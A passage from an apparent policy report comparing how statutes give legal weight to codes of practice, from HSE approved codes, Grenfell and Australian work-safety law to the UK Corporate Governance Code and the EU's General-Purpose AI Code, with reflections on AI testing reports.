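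When HSE opened the 2012 consultation, it said that changes to the codes would not alter anyone's legal responsibilities. The duties do stay the same, but a change to a code can alter how easily the prosecution proves a breach. Suppose a factory leaves a floor uncleaned for a fortnight. Under the old L24, the prosecution had only to prove the dates to show a departure from the code. Under the draft, it would also have to persuade the court that cleaning once a fortnight was not regular.

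HSE can also change the status of text without changing its wording. When it merged five codes on explosive atmospheres, its draft gave approved status to some guidance and turned some approved text into guidance.

Precise wording can also mislead, as one of APIL's examples shows. In *Bassie v Merseyside*, a 2005 Court of Appeal case, a man slipped on dust in a gym's equipment room and broke his kneecap. Staff cleaned the room once a week, the minimum in the old code, but the employer had still breached the regulations. The figure APIL wanted to keep, "at least once a week", would have misled an employer who read it as a target. APIL suggested different cleaning schedules for different kinds of room, which would deal with this problem but make the code longer.

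### How long revisions take

The Robens Committee favoured codes partly because experts could revise them quickly, but in practice some revisions have been quick and others slow. The table gives the dates for four codes, taken mainly from Health and Safety Bulletin, HSE's list of editions and the minister's answer of March 2014.

| Code | Earlier text | Plan to revise | Consultation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
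| Docks | 1988 | 2012 | April to May 2013 | Replacement due by the end of 2014 |
| Workplace conditions (L24) | First published in 1992 | 2012 | Mid-2013 | Revised by March 2014 |
| Quarries | 2001 edition | January 2010 | July to September 2012 | Board approved changes in August 2013 |
| Hazardous substances | 2005 edition | By 2010 | June to August 2013 | Revised by March 2014 |

The changes to the quarries code were minor. They clarified the responsibilities of competent staff, brought the text into line with newer regulations on working at height and replaced fixed standards for barriers with a risk assessment. In January 2010 HSE's board agreed to consult on them, then put the work on hold because of the Löfstedt review and the government's campaign against red tape. It approved them more than three and a half years later.

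The code on hazardous substances had a similar delay. HSE had meant to publish proposals before September 2010, but waited for possible changes to the law on biological agents and then included the code in the general review. Once it had a draft and a deadline, HSE planned to finish in six months, opening the consultation on 3 June 2013 and aiming to publish the final code in early December.

These dates suggest that the steps in section 16 are not very slow. The long delays came before consultation, while a code waited for other legislation or for HSE's attention. By the time HSE replaced the docks code, it considered most of the text outdated or superseded. A code on testing AI models would go out of date much sooner, so the regulator would need a fixed timetable for reviewing it and staff free to do the work. Even a six-month process might be too slow if a new testing method made part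 of the code obsolete.

### Do businesses treat codes as compulsory?

An employer is free to depart from an approved code, but this freedom has little effect if businesses believe they must follow every line. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) argued in 2013 that many employers read only the code and never the regulation behind it. That is plausible, but it was the lawyers' impression, and they offered no survey to support it.

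The best-documented example concerns ordinary guidance, not an approved code. Many businesses paid for annual tests of kettles, microwaves and other portable electrical appliances, although the Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 did not require annual testing. Some people who gave evidence to Löfstedt traced the misunderstanding to the guidance. HSE reissued the guidance in April 2011 to correct the misunderstanding, but businesses were still complaining about the tests later that year, and HSE published another version in April 2012. Löfstedt's progress report cites HSE's estimate that offices could be wasting up to £30 million a year on this testing.

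Löfstedt also cited an estimate that uncertainty about regulation costs business over £880 million a year, but that figure covers regulation of every kind and includes the cost of doing too little to comply as well as too much. Excessive caution also has causes besides the wording of official documents. Löfstedt found that employers kept unnecessary records because they feared being sued, and that consultants sold them advice that went beyond the law. There is therefore good evidence that businesses do more than the law requires, but little that measures how far approved codes are responsible.

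HSE has tried to deal with the problem in two ways. *Revised guidance to protect the health, safety and welfare of workers* said the new L24 would help employers understand their obligations and "so reduce the risks of over compliance". In January 2012, HSE also set up an independent panel to hear complaints that an inspector's advice was wrong or went beyond the law. By October 2013 the panel had considered one case. HSE's early explanation was that the panel could hear only recent complaints from businesses that had first tried other routes, but most businesses may also prefer to follow an inspector's advice rather than argue about it.

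### Revisions under way in 2026

HSE is reviewing L24 again, and the review has drawn public attention mainly because of hot weather. HSE's *What the law says* states that the code suggests a minimum temperature for indoor work. Unions want a legal maximum of 30°C, or 27°C for strenuous jobs, according to the British Safety Council's *Legal maximum working temperature HSE to review workplace code of practice*. HRreview's *New rules could let workers stop in heatwaves* reports that HSE is unlikely to go that far. According to the article, the revised code is expected to recommend that employers assess the risk of heat stress when conditions become excessively hot, then take steps such as adding rest breaks or moving shifts to cooler hours.

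If HSE puts that recommendation in the approved part of the text, an employer that carried out no assessment during a heatwave might have to prove that it had nonetheless kept the workplace at a reasonable temperature. The unions' limit would instead make a workplace at 31°C unlawful whatever the employer had done to protect its staff.

The consultation had not begun by 4 September 2026. UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026) records that Sir Stephen Timms, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, told MPs that day that HSE would launch one. As an opposition MP in 2014, Timms had asked which codes HSE had reviewed.

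Scottish Engineering's *Health and Safety Update* reports that HSE has also consulted on stricter rules for work with lead, including an update to the approved code. HSE's list of editions dates that code to 2002. HSE consulted on three asbestos proposals as well, one of them meant to make the people who check a site after removal more independent. NORAC's *HSE Announces Changes to Asbestos Regulations Following Consultation* (2026) reported in November that HSE had confirmed in its response that it would act on all three. The approved code on asbestos dates from 2013, and HSE will have to revise it wherever the new rules make its advice out of date.

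## Other legal weights a code can carry

Section 17 is one way to connect a code to a legal duty. Other statutes let courts use a code as ordinary evidence, make it a minimum standard, or treat anyone who follows it as having complied with the duty. Each arrangement determines both the consequences of departing from the code and the benefits of following it, which people often merge when they ask how binding a code is. A statute can attach severe consequences to departures and give little benefit to those who comply, or the reverse.

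An imaginary code on roof work will help to compare them. It tells contractors to put guard rails along the roof's edge. One contractor uses safety harnesses instead. Another puts up the rails exactly as the code describes, but knows that the roof has a brittle skylight, a danger the code does not mention.

### Codes that are only evidence

The weakest arrangement admits the code as evidence and leaves its weight to the court. Section 61 of Ireland's *Safety, Health and Welfare at Work Act 2005* makes a code admissible if it was in force at the time and appears to the court to give practical guidance on the requirement in question. Whether the defendant followed the code or failed to observe it is also "admissible in evidence". The contractor with rails may therefore quote the code in its own defence, and the contractor with harnesses may have it quoted against it, but neither compliance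 nor departure obliges the court to find anything.

Irish defendants face a reverse burden of proof in safety cases, but the code does not create it. Mondaq's *Defending a health and safety prosecution* explains that the burden comes from section 81 of the same Act, which works much as section 40 does in Britain. The reverse burden has limits. After an employee died in an open trench, the prosecution argued that the death was enough to show there was no safe system of work, but Mr Justice Hardiman held that a death alone could never support a serious criminal conviction.

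Most Australian work safety law follows a national model, which has no force until a parliament enacts it. Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review discussion paper* (2025) counts 27 model codes alongside the model Act and regulations. Section 275 of Tasmania's version, the *Work Health and Safety Act 2012*, makes an approved code admissible as evidence of whether someone complied with a duty. A court may also use the code as evidence of "what is known" about a hazard and rely on it to decide what was reasonably practicable.

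An approved code can help an Australian prosecutor show what a defendant should have known. The definition of "reasonably practicable" includes what the defendant knew, or ought reasonably to have known, about the risk and the ways to reduce it. Once a code recommends guard rails, a contractor can hardly claim that they were unknown in the trade. But the prosecution still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the contractor could reasonably have done more, and the model law expressly allows a defendant to show that it reached an equivalent or higher standard by another method. Following a code does not guarantee an acquittal either, since Safe Work Australia tells businesses only that it would achieve compliance "in most cases".

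### Codes that "tend" to establish liability

Two British statutes go slightly further by specifying which way the evidence counts. Under section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, breaking a rule of the Highway Code does not in itself expose anyone to prosecution, but any party to civil or criminal proceedings may rely on the failure as "tending to establish or negative any liability". This matters mainly for the advisory rules, because the rules that use "must" or "must not" restate the law, and breaking one of those is already an offence.

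In section 38(7), "establish or negative" refers only to the effect of failures to follow the Code. One side's failure can reduce the other side's liability. In a 2009 Court of Appeal judgment that the National Archives publishes, counsel relied on the Code to argue that three men on a flyover were partly to blame because they had not moved further from their car. A driver who obeyed every rule may mention it as evidence of careful driving, but section 38(7) gives that fact no special weight.

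Parliament has more control over the Highway Code than over HSE's codes, although the Highway Code carries less weight in court. A minister who wants to change the Highway Code's rules must normally lay the proposal before both Houses for forty days, and either House can block it.

Under the Building Act 1984, ministers issue "approved documents" that explain how to meet the Building Regulations. Section 7 allows a party in civil or criminal proceedings to rely on failure to comply with a relevant document as "tending to establish liability", and on proof of compliance as "tending to negative liability".

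The word "tending" leaves the burden of proof with whoever alleges a breach of the regulations. The Act also does not specify how much compliance should count in the builder's favour, and a court can find that a building broke the regulations even if its designers followed the document throughout. In practice, the construction industry gave one of these documents far more authority than the Act does.

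### Approved Document B and the Grenfell Tower fire

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, reached the outside wall and spread up the building, and 72 people died. A refurbishment finished the year before had added combustible foam insulation to the outside of the tower and covered it with panels of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin aluminium sheets.

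The Building Regulations required the walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, found in his first report in October 2019 that the walls had instead helped the fire to spread.

Approved Document B, the guidance on fire safety, gave designers of tall buildings two main ways to meet this requirement. They could put a mock-up of the complete wall through a large fire test, or they could choose materials by their individual ratings, using an outer surface rated Class 0 and insulation of limited combustibility.

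Class 0 was a British rating based on small-sample tests of how flame spread across a surface and how much heat the product gave off. It was a poor guide to how a whole wall would behave, because a panel's aluminium skin could protect its plastic core long enough to earn the rating in a small test, but in a real fire the skin gave way and the core burned.

The Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that Class 0 was the wrong standard for such panels and that governments had missed repeated chances to replace it:

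- In 1999, after a fatal cladding fire in the Scottish town of Irvine, a Commons committee recommended that cladding on tall buildings should either be non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. The government added the test to the guidance but kept Class 0 as an alternative.
- In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a test that the government had commissioned. It did not publish the result or tighten the guidance.
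- In 2013, the coroner who had investigated six deaths in a fire at Lakanal House, in south London, asked for a review of Approved Document B. The department responsible had not completed one when Grenfell Tower burned.

The report concluded that the department was well aware of the danger by 2016.

The Inquiry also found that people in the industry commonly treated Approved Document B as a definitive statement of the law. A designer who asked only whether a panel was Class 0 did not consider whether the wall would resist the spread of fire, as the regulations required. The text was ambiguous too. After the fire, the department maintained that "filler", in a paragraph about insulation, had always covered the cores of panels. Many in the industry had not read it that way, and on their reading a designer could follow all of the guidance and still choose panels like those at Grenfell.

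Grenfell is only partly an example of people obeying a bad code, because the foam insulation did not meet the guidance either. The Inquiry found that manufacturers had misled their customers about how their products behaved in fire, and it severely criticised the architects, fire engineers, contractors and council building inspectors. Some of them used the existing guidance so carelessly that better guidance might not have prevented the disaster. But it would have removed the argument that the panels were acceptable and given a diligent inspector a plain reason to reject them.

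The Inquiry made 58 recommendations. It called for an urgent review of Approved Document B and for academics and fire engineers to join the bodies that advise on the guidance. It also recommended that each section carry a clear warning that following the guidance will not necessarily satisfy the regulations. In February 2025 the government accepted 49 of the recommendations in full and the other nine in principle. The following month it removed Class 0 from Approved Document B in England.

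Ministers had already dealt with the most dangerous materials through regulations. Since December 2018, these have banned combustible materials, with some exceptions, from the external walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres high. Because the ban is in regulations rather than guidance, a builder who breaks it cannot argue that they achieved the same safety in another way.

Section 7 of the Building Act still allows a builder to rely on compliance. The warning that the Inquiry recommended would describe the law correctly but may not change much in practice. Designers would learn that the guidance could be inadequate but not where, and a small firm is unlikely to find a flaw that the department's own advisers missed or kept quiet about.

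### A duty to match the code

Queensland has made it much riskier to depart from a code. Since 1 July 2018, section 26A of its *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* has required a business to comply with an approved code or to manage the risks in a different way that provides a standard of safety "equivalent to or higher than the standard required under the code". Failure to do either is an offence in itself. The prosecution does not have to prove that anybody was in danger, although the maximum penalty is higher if the failure exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury.

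This is close to the test that Howes Percival wrongly attributed to British law. A British contractor could admit that its harnesses were slightly less safe than guard rails and still argue that the rails would have cost far too much. In Queensland, the general duties allow that argument but section 26A does not, so the same contractor would have broken the law unless the code itself allowed for cost.

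Section 26A does not specify who has to prove that the alternative was good enough. Under ordinary criminal principles, the prosecution would have to prove that the contractor neither followed the code nor matched it. A court might instead treat the alternative as an exception that the defendant must prove. The burden of proof matters because experts will often disagree about which of two safety methods is better.

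New South Wales copied the rule in nearly the same words in the NSW Parliament's *Industrial Relations and Other Legislation Amendment (Workplace Protections) Bill 2025*. The NSW Government's *Commencement Proclamation* (2025) brought the new section into force on 1 July 2026. The state had 30 codes in August 2025, according to a law firm's briefing, Baker McKenzie's *Australia NSW WHS Codes of Practice now legally binding on PCBUs* (2025). The list on the regulator's page, SafeWork NSW's *Codes of practice*, has since grown to about 50.

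SafeWork NSW explains that in these codes "must" usually marks a requirement found elsewhere in the law, "may" marks an option, and "should" marks the standard that a business has to meet or match. Many of the codes date from 2019 to 2022, before that duty existed, when a sentence containing "should" was only evidence of what was reasonably practicable. Mallesons' *NSW Approved Safety Codes of Practice are now mandatory*, another law firm's briefing, gives the example of the 2021 code on psychological hazards at work, such as bullying and excessive workloads. Many organisations saw that code as a description of best practice when it came out, but it is now a legal minimum. The firm thinks prosecutions may increase, and notes that unions can bring them as well as the regulator. It adds that company officers must now take care that the business meets section 26A.

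Despite this severity, following a code gives a business only modest protection. It satisfies section 26A, but the general duties still apply. SafeWork NSW warns that codes may not cover every hazard and that businesses must also consider the hazards a code leaves out. The contractor who put up guard rails but ignored the skylight has followed the code and could still be guilty of failing to protect its workers.

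### Safe harbours

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires social media companies, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, writes codes that recommend measures for doing so. Under section 49, a provider that takes the recommended measures "is to be treated as complying" with the duty. This is a full safe harbour, because Ofcom cannot fine the provider for breaching that duty even if the measures turn out to be inadequate.

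A provider may use other measures, and departing from a code does not in itself make it liable. It must, however, keep a written record of:

- the recommended measures that it has not taken
- the measures that it is using instead
- how those measures amount to compliance with the duty
- how it has taken account of users' freedom of expression and privacy.

If Ofcom investigates, it must consider, where relevant, whether the alternatives cover all the areas of the service that the Act lists and whether they include safeguards for expression and privacy. The Act contains no presumption of breach like the one in section 17, but the provider must set out its case when it adopts the alternative. Under a duty like this, the hotel whose caretaker kept no log would have been in breach even if its water was safe.

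Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* records that companies and campaigners objected to the safe harbour when Ofcom consulted on the first codes. Airbnb argued that companies might adopt a recommended measure for certainty when a different one would work better. Children's charities and others feared that companies already doing more than the codes recommended would cut back. A witness later told a UK Parliament committee that the incentive was "not to do the best but to do exactly what you are told".

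Every provider must assess the risks on its own service, but if it identifies one for which the codes recommend nothing, it can leave that risk unaddressed and still count as complying. This was campaigners' most serious complaint. The Online Safety Act Network, a campaign group, proposed closing the gap with one more measure, recommending that providers address every risk they had identified.

Ofcom replied that the Act did not permit such a measure. The codes have to be clear and detailed enough for a provider to know what each measure involves, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the provider had earned the protection. Ofcom also has to be satisfied that each measure is proportionate, and it could not assess the cost of an instruction as open-ended as "address every risk". It did strengthen the internal governance measures, so that companies would report on and audit the risks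 that remained after they had followed the codes.

Ofcom's reply shows a difficulty with any safe harbour. A code must be precise to give people certainty, but a precise code will omit whatever its drafters did not foresee. A broad duty would normally cover those omissions, but under a safe harbour, following the code is enough to satisfy the duty. Section 17 gives the contractor with the skylight no such reason to stop at what the code lists, because a British court can still ask whether the contractor did everything reasonably practicable.

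Critics were predicting how companies would behave, since the first codes had not yet taken effect. *Holes not fixed*, a response to the final text by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, repeated the warning that companies could roll back protections in a "race to the bottom". An MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act* (2025) concluded that omissions from the codes matter more because following the codes protects a company from penalties.

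The obvious remedy is to update the codes often. Ofcom can make small changes faster than HSE, because it can skip consultation and the usual parliamentary stage if the minister agrees that an amendment is minor. Larger changes have also come fairly quickly. The government's technology department, DSIT, published *Draft amendments No2 to the illegal content codes of practice* (2026) on 18 June, five weeks after another draft amendment.

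### Departure and compliance compared

The table runs roughly from the weakest legal effect to the strongest. It includes section 17 for comparison.

| Statute | Effect of departing from the code | Effect of following it | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's 2005 Act, section 61 | The court may hear it as evidence | The court may hear it as evidence | The prosecution proves the breach, but a separate section puts the burden on practicability on the defendant |
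| Australia's model law, section 275 | Evidence of a breach, of what was known and of what was practicable | Evidence of compliance | The prosecution proves the breach, including what was practicable |
| Road Traffic Act 1988, section 38 | Tends to establish or negative liability | No special effect | Whoever alleges liability proves it |
| Building Act 1984, section 7 | Tends to establish liability | Tends to negative liability | Whoever alleges a breach proves it |
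| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, section 17 | The court treats the point as proved unless satisfied otherwise | Evidence of compliance | The prosecution proves the departure, then the defendant proves that it met the duty in another way |
| Queensland's 2011 Act, section 26A | An offence, unless the alternative is at least as safe | Satisfies section 26A but not the general duties | Not specified, but probably the prosecution |
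| New South Wales's 2011 Act, section 26A | As in Queensland | As in Queensland | As in Queensland |
| Online Safety Act 2023, section 49 | No automatic liability, but the provider must keep records | Ofcom must treat the provider as complying | The provider records how its alternative complies, and Ofcom decides whether it does |

The regimes rank differently in the two middle columns. Queensland's rule is the harshest on departures, while the Online Safety Act is by far the most generous to those who comply. The best choice depends partly on whether a code is likely to require too much or too little. If it requires too much, Queensland's rule forces businesses to waste money, whereas an online service can record its reasons and do something else. If it requires too little, Queensland's general duties still apply, but a safe harbour protects everyone who relies on the code until the regulator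 corrects it. Section 17 works tolerably in both cases because the court always returns to the duty itself, but it gives businesses less certainty than a safe harbour does.

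## Comply or explain in company law, and how good the explanations are

The UK Corporate Governance Code, which describes how the board of a listed company should work, operates by "comply or explain". It relies on publicity, whereas the codes compared so far all carry some weight with a court or a regulator. Companies have published explanations for their departures from the code for more than thirty years, and researchers have graded many of them.

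### From the Cadbury Report to the 2024 Code

In 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code of best practice for boards. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, the Cadbury Report asked companies to say whether they followed the code and to explain why where they did not. William Kay, a journalist at the Financial Times, soon named the system "comply or explain". It rests on the idea that companies differ too much for one set of board arrangements to suit them all. More than 50 countries have since imitated it.

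The Combined Code replaced Cadbury's code in 1998 and later became the UK Corporate Governance Code. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes the code and regulates auditing and company reporting. The current version took effect in January 2025, except for a provision on internal controls that followed a year later. It contains broad principles and 41 provisions. One principle is that the chair of the board should show objective judgement. Under related, more exact provisions, the chair should be independent when appointed, should not also be the chief executive and should serve no more than nine years.

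The Code binds companies only through the UK Listing Rules, which they accept when they list their shares in London. Flockhart notes in *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* that these rules oblige companies to disclose departures from the Code's provisions. A company can therefore reject a provision without breaking the rules, as long as it discloses this and gives its reasons. Shareholders then decide whether the explanation is good enough. Companies must, however, apply the Code's principles and report on them.

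### How this differs from section 17

A company that explains a departure addresses a different audience from a defendant under section 17 and has to show something different.

| | Section 17 | Comply or explain |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the answer | Magistrates or a jury | Shareholders and other readers of the annual report |
| What the answer must show | That the defendant met its legal duty in another way | A reason for the departure |
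| What follows a poor answer | The court treats the point as proved, and may convict | Nothing, unless shareholders vote against directors, sell their shares or press for change |
| Whether the answer is public | Yes, but only if there is a trial | Yes, in every annual report |

The FRC wants companies to give more than a reason for not complying. Its *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) advises them to describe the background, justify the alternative, address any risks it creates, say when they expect to comply, and write persuasively in plain language. Companies decide how fully to cover each point.

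The guidance praises an explanation from Rolls-Royce. The Code says that the chair of the committee that sets executives' pay should already have served on such a committee for a year. When the committee's chair left at the end of 2019, Rolls-Royce appointed Irene Dorner, who had served for five months. The company admitted departing from the Code and listed compensating experience that shareholders could weigh, including six of the committee's meetings and two years running human resources for 55,000 staff at HSBC.

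Other explanations are harder to judge. The Code recommends that an outsider review the board's performance at least every three years. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) criticises a company that said only that it had used an anonymous questionnaire and thought this sufficient. In the FRC's stronger version, the company explains that an external review was due in 2021, that the board kept changing, and that it carried out internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the help of an outside survey. The reader learns much more, but still cannot tell whether the internal reviews were adequate, which a defendant under section 17 would have to prove.

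One clear advantage of comply or explain is that a listed company has to explain any departure from the code every year, before anything has gone wrong. An employer that departs from an approved safety code may never have to account for it unless an inspector visits or someone is hurt.

### What companies write when they depart

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from December 1998 to June 2004. They checked each company in each year against eight provisions of the Combined Code and found compliance in 84.7% of 10,288 observations. The rate rose from 76.7% at the start to 91.4% at the end. More than 90% of the companies departed from at least one of these provisions in 1998, and 44% still did in 2004.

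The explanations were much less impressive. Companies gave none for 17% of departures, although the rules required one. Many of the explanations they did give were so general that they could have come from any company. Reuters, for example, wrote in 1999 that it considered a senior independent director "to be unnecessary at present". The researchers classed an explanation as specific if it contained facts about the company that a reader could check. BBA, an engineering group, met this standard in 1998 when it said that three non-executive directors had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle before choosing a senior one.

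Roughly two in ten departures from the code had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. The researchers did not ask whether the reasons made business sense, so even the last figure is a generous estimate of how many explanations were good. Companies also tended to repeat the same explanation each year until they complied. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) again reported rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations when they published the work as a journal article.

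A later study, *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015), applied more detailed criteria to the 350 largest listed companies, excluding investment trusts, in 2004/5 and 2011/12. The share departing from at least one provision fell from 75% to 47%. The first figure is higher than the 44% for 2004 partly because a stricter version of the Code had just come into force. Among companies that departed, the share that did not give specific explanations rose from 55% to 60%. The largest hundred did somewhat better than the rest, perhaps because more people read their reports.

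The average explanation grew from 74 words to 87, and nearly all were difficult to read. Shrives and Brennan also used Turnitin, plagiarism-detection software, to check 32 explanations of why one person was both chair and chief executive. Companies had borrowed phrases from the Code but seldom from one another. Just over a third matched student essays, apparently because the students had quoted them.

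No auditor raised a concern about any of these companies' compliance, although there were 537 departures in the first period and 253 in the second. Auditors had to check only whether companies had disclosed departures from nine of the provisions, and did not have to assess the explanations.

The FRC reviews a new sample of annual reports every year. The number of companies disclosing a departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63, then 28, then 25 in 2025. Some of the fall probably came from more companies following a provision on directors' pensions. Companies had often departed from it, but only three did in 2025. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), published in November, reports a rise to 39 companies out of 100. This was the first review under the 2024 Code, so the rise may partly reflect the new text as well as a change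 in attitudes.

All these figures depend on companies reporting honestly. In its reviews, the FRC has found several companies that claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from a provision without disclosing it. A low number of reported departures may therefore mean either that companies are following the Code or that they are not disclosing their departures.

The FRC's opinion of the explanations has varied. According to FM magazine's *UK FRC*, the 2023 review found that some companies departing from the code gave a date for complying but no reason for the departure. The FRC (2025) said that companies were increasingly giving clear explanations suited to their circumstances. In 2026 it said the quality was inconsistent and needed to improve. These are general impressions, so they do not show whether companies explain themselves better now than in 2011/12.

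### Do investors punish bad explanations?

If investors punished bad explanations, companies would have a reason to write better ones. Arcot and colleagues used share prices to test whether investors do. They put companies that complied or gave specific explanations in one portfolio, and companies that gave general explanations or none in another. The first portfolio returned about 5% a year more than the second. Adjusting for company size and book-to-market ratio widened the gap to more than 12% a year.

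The researchers concluded from this gap in returns that investors had not punished the poor explainers. If investors had marked the shares down as soon as the annual reports appeared, the price would have fallen at once and later returns would have been normal. The persistent gap suggests that investors overlooked published information. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while, and because they chose companies that were in the index at the end of 2003, which left out any that had already failed.

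The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, and its explanations were poor or missing. Shareholders apparently did not object while profits were good. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Shareholders then pressed for compliance rather than a better explanation, and the company appointed five non-executive directors between March and September 2005.

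In March, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that investors and their advisers had come to view departures from the code with suspicion, and that companies were claiming full compliance even when another arrangement would have served shareholders better. The Institute of Directors article *From principles to prosperity* attributes this to changes in share ownership. Large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to discuss governance with each one. The article's author, who used to support comply or explain, thinks a company now risks an angry reaction if it departs from any provision, so few will do so.

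Investors can put pressure on companies over issues they care about. The *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, counted ten reports on executive pay that at least 20% of voters opposed, down from 20 in 2025. Shareholders defeated none of them. These votes concerned pay rather than explanations under the Code, so they show only that shareholders use their power sparingly.

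Investors thus seem to punish some departures from the code, and bad results, more readily than bad explanations, which weakens the incentive to explain well. If a careful explanation attracts as much suspicion as a careless one, a company's safest course is to comply or claim to comply.

### The value of being allowed to depart

Defenders of comply or explain argue that a rigid rule would sometimes do harm. If a director resigns without notice, the board may have too few independent members, and rushing to appoint a replacement could be worse than waiting. Small companies may not need every committee that suits a multinational. In its 2026 review, the FRC found that smaller companies departed from the code slightly more often than larger ones, and that some of them explained their departures briefly and well.

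Some financial evidence supports this view. In the study by Arcot and colleagues, companies that departed from the Code and gave specific explanations earned returns similar to those of companies that complied. *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime* concludes that flexibility benefits shareholders through higher company values and returns. However, well-run companies may simply be better at both earning money and explaining themselves, so the returns suggest only that a justified departure need not hurt shareholders.

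Arcot and colleagues also tried to measure where flexibility was useful. For each provision, they divided the number of specific explanations by the number of unexplained departures. A ratio above one suggests that more companies used the flexibility well than abused it. The ratio was highest for the provisions on the senior independent director and the audit committee, and below one for three others, including the rule that non-executives should make up at least a third of the board. Since about 98% of companies already followed that rule, the researchers thought little would be lost by making it compulsory.

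The ratio is crude, because a company may have a good reason that it never writes down, and a specific explanation may still be a bad one. Some of the benefit would also remain under a compulsory rule. For instance, a grace period would cover most temporary departures, and the researchers found only one company that stopped complying and gave a specific, non-temporary reason. But their approach is useful because it treats each provision separately, so a code could be strict about some matters and flexible about others.

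### Would readers of AI test reports do any better?

Public explanations can discipline a company only if readers can tell a good explanation from a bad one, have some power over the company, and have a motive to use it. Shareholders in a listed company are unusually well placed because they can find out who sits on the board and vote directors out, and their own money is at stake. Even so, they have left many poor explanations unchallenged.

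None of these studies covered AI developers, so the comparison has to be based on how AI tests work and who reads the results. Suppose a code recommended a hundred attempts at each hacking task, and a developer stopped after ten because the model's results had "levelled off". A specialist could check that claim if the developer published the success rate after each attempt, but nobody could if the developer wrote only that the testing was appropriate for the model. Most customers would learn little from either explanation.

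Anyone can confirm that a company's chair is also its chief executive, but even an outside specialist cannot repeat a dangerous-capability test without access to the same version of the model, often with its safeguards removed. The developer may also have a good reason to withhold details, since a full account of which questions about pathogens the model answered correctly could help the people the test was meant to guard against.

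The readers best able to judge a test report often have the least power over the company. Independent researchers can publish criticism but cannot vote against the directors. Large customers and investors have more influence, but their interests differ from those of the people at risk. A customer may want the most capable model available, and an investor may lose money if further tests delay its release. Under the Corporate Governance Code, companies are expected to explain themselves to shareholders, who will lose money if the board fails. If a model helps someone build a weapon, however, most of the victims will be neither customers nor investors.

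Readers also could not safely wait for bad results the way Morrison's shareholders did. Those shareholders could see from falling profits that something was wrong while there was still time to change the board. Severe misuse of an AI model may be rare, so several years without it would be little evidence that the developer's tests were adequate, and the first clear sign of a problem could be a catastrophe.

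The grading method that Arcot and colleagues used would transfer easily to AI. A researcher could list the details that a testing code asks for, such as the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the computing time, then count how many each developer reports. They could also sort the reasons for omissions into specific, general and missing. This would measure how complete the reports are, though a complete report can still describe a poor test.

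Requiring an outside check would help only if the checker examined the tests themselves. An assessor who merely confirmed that a report had a section on elicitation would add as little as the auditors did in Shrives and Brennan's sample. A regulator with technical staff, access to the models and the power to demand more testing would meet the conditions better than the public does. The EU has moved in this direction by having providers that do not sign its Code explain their compliance to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

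## What signing or not signing the EU's AI Code changes

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code) is voluntary, but every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must comply with the AI Act. A signatory can show that it complies by following the Code. A company that has not signed must make its own case to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, whose AI Office supervises these companies. As under section 17, companies are free to use another method but are expected to justify it. However, the two laws differ at almost every step, and one important part of the EU's was unclear until legislators amended it in July 2026.

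### What Articles 53 and 55 require

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, from translation to programming, and other companies can build their own products on it. Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties in some circumstances.

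Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can add other models to the group. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The evaluation must follow standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

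"State of the art" is about as vague as the "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment that British regulations require. Article 55 also has no equivalent of "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a provider that thinks another month of testing would cost too much has to rely on the general EU principle that legal requirements should be proportionate.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model. It could not use these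 powers until 2 August 2026.

### How the Code was written

The Act required a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after it came into force. On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited people to take part, and it appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and the second was nearly twice as long as the first. They finished the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline.

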